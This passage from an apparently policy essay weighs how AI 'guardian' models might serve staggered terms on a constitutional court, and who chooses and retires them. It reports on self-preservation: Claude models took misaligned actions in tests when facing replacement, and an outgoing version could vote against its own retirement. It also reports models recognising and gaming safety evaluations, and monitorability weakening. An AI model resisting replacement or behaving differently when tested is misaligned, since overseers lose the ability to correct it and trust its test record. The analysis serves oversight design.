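Training a successor free of a retired version's influence would be expensive. Restarting from an existing base model is cheap, but a new base requires long initial training on a huge body of text. Enough human-written text may be hard to find, since Gilestro notes projections that the supply will run out within a few years. People also grade far more slowly than models do. Using another company's model is easier, but that model has its own leanings, which no majority chose. A staggered guardian would also have eight serving versions whose writings could enter the training data, and Vo and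 colleagues leave open what happens to a trait when several sources mix.

Gilestro's mathematical model may offer a less demanding way. Each generation trains on *n* samples from its parent and *m* samples of independent real data. If *m* is small compared with *n*, the lineage keeps about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the variety in the real data. With ten real samples per generation, it keeps about 95 per cent, however many samples come from the parent.

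That is encouraging for anyone who wants rare views to survive, but a term limit works only if the parent's influence falls. In the same model, the child takes an average share *h* = *n*/(*n* + *m*) of its make-up from the parent, where *n* is the number of inherited samples and *m* the number of real ones. With 200 inherited samples and ten real ones, *h* is about 0.95. A little independent text could keep a minority reading of the constitution alive, but ending the predecessor's influence would take much more.

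Independent data is also more effective when it is concentrated. In one of Gilestro's simulations with ten topics, real data aimed at a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten preserved 7 per cent. This fits Conmy's success with 660 well-chosen questions. A training office could commission independent answers on constitutional questions and use synthetic data for grammar and arithmetic, but it would still miss any leaning that nobody had thought to ask about.

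The office could at least measure what it was passing on. Dubiński and colleagues compared a student trained on its teacher's answers with a control trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same prompts. The office could likewise train a second candidate without the retired version's text and compare the two candidates' rulings. This would require another training run, and because of the owl result, the office would need to repeat the comparison under several system prompts.

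The argument's fourth premise therefore holds only in part. A version's vote ends on a known date, but its influence ends only if the law also controls how its successors are trained.

### The case for continuity

Some inheritance may be good. Judges also learn from their predecessors' rulings, and some work for a judge before becoming one, as Brett Kavanaugh did for Anthony Kennedy. People make contracts and plan their lives on the assumption that the law will not change whenever a judge is replaced. A guardian whose versions had nothing in common might also lose the respect that Madison thought came with age.

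Inheritance could also protect minorities. If a party hostile to a minority won several elections in a row, its appointees would still have some of their predecessors' values and might be less willing to remove a right. That would add to the delay that staggered terms provide but cannot guarantee. But inheritance would slow the recovery after the party lost power, because its appointees would pass some of their hostility on to their replacements.

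The comparison with judges is weakest on how influence is passed on. A judge learns from many people who disagree with one another, and can give reasons for following some and rejecting others. A new version might learn mainly from one predecessor, and a leaning passed on through lists of numbers comes with no reasons that anyone could dispute. A majority that values continuity can openly tell its version to respect precedent, and the next majority can reverse that instruction, though it can't reverse a leaning that nobody has noticed.

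## Choosing the successor version and handing over

A timetable fixes when a seat on a guardian changes hands, but not who fills it. A president appointing a judge picks a lawyer with a record of opinions, articles or arguments in court. A new version of an AI guardian has to be built first, so its makers can do much of the choosing before any legislator votes.

### Who controls each step

Appointing a model would take at least five steps. The last column shows who would probably control each step if a state bought its guardian from a commercial developer and passed no special rules.

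| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Somebody writes the values and rules for the model | The developer's staff |
| Training | Engineers choose the base model, the data and the graders, and produce candidates | The developer |
| Testing | Testers run candidates on sample cases and look for faults | The developer and any outsiders it admits |
| Approval | Elected officials vote on a candidate | The appointing majority |
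| Installation | Engineers load the approved weights and instructions | Whoever runs the computers |

If the appointing majority can only vote on one finished model, the developer may in effect choose the successor. For example, on a scale of police powers from 0 (the tightest limits on the police) to 100 (the loosest), the majority might want a guardian at 40 when the outgoing version is at 80 and will stay if the vote fails. The majority prefers any model between 0 and 80 to the outgoing one, so a developer that prefers 75 can offer a model at 75 and expect it to pass. The seat then moves 5 points instead of the 40 the majority wanted. The majority would do better if developers competed or if it could send a candidate back for changes.

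The developer can also choose among models that all satisfy the specification. Training involves chance, so the same text can produce different models. The developer could train twenty candidates, privately test them on a few hundred constitutional questions and submit the one whose answers it liked best. Legislators who compared that model with the specification would find nothing wrong. A law could require the developer to register each training run before it starts and hand over every resulting model. The legislature could then choose one, or draw one by lottery, from all the candidates that pass the tests.

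### Who writes the specification

Writing the specification is the step a legislature could most easily take over. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, point out that these documents are in plain English, so a legislator's aide could mark one up without consulting an engineer. An edit also affects everything later in the process, from training data to evaluation. Developers' employees now write most of the text, with some outside consultation.

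Only Anthropic and OpenAI, by their account, publish stand-alone documents of this kind. Anthropic's document allows for the possibility that Claude will find part of it unethical, while OpenAI's tells models always to follow its commands. A state that bought a ready-made model would get one company's answer to whether a guardian may disregard its own charter, probably without debating the question.

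The US government already tries to influence the values of AI models through executive orders, procurement rules and actions by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. McMullan and Frazier argue that a law dictating political content in a company's own document would probably fail under the First Amendment. But the government has more freedom as a customer. It can refuse to buy models whose documents do not meet its requirements, and an executive order against "woke AI" relies on that power.

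Because the government would be buying the guardian, free speech protections would do little to stop a majority from writing the specification itself. The harder problem is that executive agencies do most of a government's buying, and a guardian has to restrain the executive, among other bodies. A ministry that wrote the specification into the contract would be choosing the guardian that restrains it. The law should let only the officials with the power to appoint the guardian write the specification, and limit the ministry to paying for it.

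*Living constitutions* proposes that a wider group write the constitutions of state-backed national models, with Denmark as its example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. According to the paper, citizens' input alone would be mostly tokenism, so the committee needs real authority. If people still disagree about a provision after informed discussion, the minority's wording is recorded beside the majority's. A later majority could then adopt that wording, much as it might adopt a dissenting opinion. But a guardian has to rule one way or the other, and the paper leaves the handling of contested provisions to training and deployment, where the developer has the most control.

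Its simulations also show that the process depends heavily on the developers. They use 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee that is half developers, and a provision passes with at least half the votes. Honest members vote for a harmful provision 15 per cent of the time, and hostile members 95 per cent of the time. The process met its safety standard in at least 95 per cent of runs even when 55 per cent of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions.

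If every citizen is hostile, however, a harmful provision gets on average about 24 votes from the 25 citizens and 4 from the 25 developers, which is enough to pass. If developers hold 38 of the 50 seats, the total falls to about 17 and the provision fails. *Living constitutions* acknowledges that this protection reduces citizens' power. The protection also assumes that every developer is honest. With 38 hostile developers and 12 honest citizens, the harmful provision would get about 38 votes. The simulations did not include hostile developers, but the design of a guardian would have to allow for them, because developers also control the training.

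### What a majority can know about a candidate

Nominees to the US Supreme Court usually decline to say how they would rule on live issues, and presidents have sometimes misjudged them. A model can answer ten thousand hypothetical cases overnight. A legislature could therefore know more about a candidate version than senators know about any nominee, as long as the model rules in office as it does in tests.

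That condition is in doubt because many models now show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test affected a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for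 the earlier Opus 5.

Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. A legislature would need that estimate, because a version that protected minorities more carefully when it detected a test could have a perfect test record and then rule quite differently in office.

Other models have the same problem. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online post, the testing organisation Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early copies of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months.

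Running more tests would not solve this. If a candidate makes no serious error in 1,000 sample cases, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for cases like those in the sample. If the model can tell samples from real cases, ten thousand more samples would not show how it handles the real ones.

One advantage of a guardian is that its work arrives as documents, so a candidate could spend the year before its term ruling on copies of the court's real cases, without legal effect, alongside the version it will replace. The candidate would have little to help it tell these copies from cases that count. Developers already simulate deployment when they test models, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains. A trial year would cover thousands of ordinary complaints, but probably not the kind of case a guardian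 exists for, such as a government's attempt to postpone an election.

A review of Anthropic's safety case shows how much outsiders can currently establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed, though it lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect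 a higher risk.

Limited capabilities would be much less reassuring in a guardian. A weak model can do little harm as an office assistant, but a guardian has legal power from its first day, and it needs no special ability to uphold a law it should strike down. Jurkovic and colleagues also called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

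METR had much wider access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Legislators with only the public version of such a review would have the evaluators' conclusions without much of the evidence.

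Developers can also decide who tests their models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to the model before release, although similar American organisations had it. A country that bought its guardian abroad could be in the same position. The law would have to give official testers, including some chosen by the opposition, a right to full access, and it should give the developer no veto over what they publish.

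Even testers with full access would lack an agreed standard. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Testing may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. This is a reason to prefer a slightly outdated model as guardian, even though a newer one would probably resist attackers better.

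A majority can therefore know which text it chose and how a candidate performs in tests, but it cannot be confident how the candidate will act in the rare cases that matter most. Presidents have a similar problem when they appoint judges. Nobody planned David Souter's move to the left, but a developer could deliberately make a model behave unexpectedly, and any unexpected behavior could be the same in every seat that the developer supplied.

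### If nobody agrees on a successor

Suppose a seat is due to pass from a version party A chose to one party B will choose. B governs, but the appointment needs some of A's votes. How hard each side bargains depends on what happens if they fail to agree.

| If there is no agreement | Whose version votes meanwhile | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The old version stays | A's | A |
| The seat lies empty | Nobody's | Any government that wants weaker review |
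| A reserve that A chose earlier serves | A's | A |
| A reserve that B chooses alone serves | B's | B |
| A reserve serves after a draw among retired versions | A's or B's | A, but less |

Holdover, which lets the old version stay until a successor is chosen, rewarded delay in Spain. It is more dangerous with software, because a party with enough votes to block a successor could keep its version permanently. A holdover rule for a guardian would need a final date after which the old version's votes no longer count.

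An empty seat has a less obvious effect on the bargaining. Suppose A's versions hold five of the nine seats and one of them retires. If B fills the seat, B's versions lead five to four. If the seat stays empty, the guardian splits four to four, and under a German-style rule a law survives a tie. B's laws are safe either way, so A gains little from blocking, but B also has little reason to compromise. A government could even leave several seats empty until the guardian had too few versions to sit.

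A reserve version can fill the seat, and a stored model can start the same day, but choosing the reserve is difficult. If B could name it alone, B would never need A's votes. Choosing at random among retired versions is fairer. If A had chosen half of those versions, blocking a successor would give A an even chance of keeping the seat's vote. A would still gain from blocking, but on average only half as much as under holdover, and it could not count on the gain.

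The law must also specify whether a delay shortens the successor's term, as in Spain, or pushes back the timetable, as in Germany. Spain's rule suits a guardian better because later governments still make their appointments on the planned dates. B loses part of its version's term under this rule, but the draw at least limits what A gains from the delay.

### Replacing a faulty version early

A version can also develop a fault in the middle of its term, such as being swayed by a certain style of legal brief. The faulty version then stays until its term ends unless there is a procedure for replacing it early. But a government that dislikes a version's rulings could use such a procedure to look for a fault that justifies replacing it, and would probably find one, because any large model is likely to have some weakness.

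Governments already act against deployed models on security grounds. Kelly notes that in June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. The government claimed there was a risk of jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards. Its concern may well have been sound, but the same power would let the executive suspend a guardian that was about to rule against it.

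The temptation to remove a version early would be weaker if its replacement served only the rest of the term, under the same specification. Suppose B removes one of A's versions six years into an eighteen-year term. If the replacement started a new term under B's specification, B would gain eighteen years. Under the French rule for judges, B would gain only the twelve years left in the term. If A's specification also stayed in force, B would gain only what it could change through retraining.

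That could still be a lot if B controlled the training office. The rule also fails if the fault is in the specification, such as a badly drafted clause, because a new model trained on the same text could have the same fault. It also doesn't control when a version is removed, and removing one the week before a ruling could turn a five-to-four defeat for the government into a tie.

The American idea of naming backups along with each justice would work better. The majority that appoints a version could approve a reserve at the same time, built from a different base model so that the two are less likely to share a weakness. The reserve could also have its own wording of the specification, to guard against drafting errors. A later government that removed the first version would get another chosen by the same majority. The reserve's authority would have to end on the original retirement date, or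 it would become another form of holdover.

The government could still run both versions privately on a pending case and report a fault only if it preferred the reserve's answer. The government should therefore be able to report a fault but not rule on it. A panel of human judges could examine the evidence in secret, since publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, and release the evidence once the reserve had taken over.

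### The outgoing version

Judges near the end of their terms may be influenced by the prospect of their next job, which is known as the final period problem. A model has no next job to consider, but it might act to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The scenarios were fictional, and Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means. But it argued for its survival especially when the new model did not share its values. Under staggered terms, replacement by a model with different values would be ordinary after a change of government.

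If somebody challenged the retirement law, the guardian would hear the case, and the version due to leave could resist retirement simply by voting. Spanish constitutional judges who had stayed on past the end of their terms were in that position in 2022. The law should send all cases about versions' terms to human judges, because the other versions also have retirement dates and so a stake in these cases.

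Anthropic tries to make retirement less final and to train models to respond better to it. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews retiring models and records their preferences about future models, without promising to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview procedure, which the company then developed.

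Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. After retiring it, Anthropic kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

Interviews with a retiring version might help a court by recording how it explained its approach to difficult cases, although Anthropic warns that the context can bias a model's answers. Opus 3 also said it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Such inheritance between guardians would undermine a term limit, so interviews with retiring versions should stay out of their successors' training data.

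### Recalling a retired version

A retired version whose weights survive could return to fill a gap, as senior justices would in the American plans. The danger is that a government with the files could first run every retired version on the pending case, then recall one that ruled in its favour. Anyone who recalls a human judge has to guess how that judge will vote. If ten versions have retired and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of ruling for the government, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If a lottery picks the version, the government's chance is 30 per cent.

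The law should allow a retired version to be recalled only to fill a gap. It should require that the version be chosen by lot and that the recall end on a set date. It should also forbid giving a retired version a new term. Otherwise, a party that won an election could bring back a version it favoured from forty years earlier, and terms would become renewable.

Deleting a retired guardian's weights would make it impossible to bring it back, but would also destroy evidence that investigators might need to examine old rulings or compare a successor with its predecessor. It would be better to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the court, the government and the opposition, so that none of them could open the file alone. The state would also have to stop the developer from keeping a copy. Otherwise the developer could go on selling access to the retired guardian, as Anthropic does with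 Opus 3, and any lawyer who subscribed could practise arguments on a version that might return to the bench.
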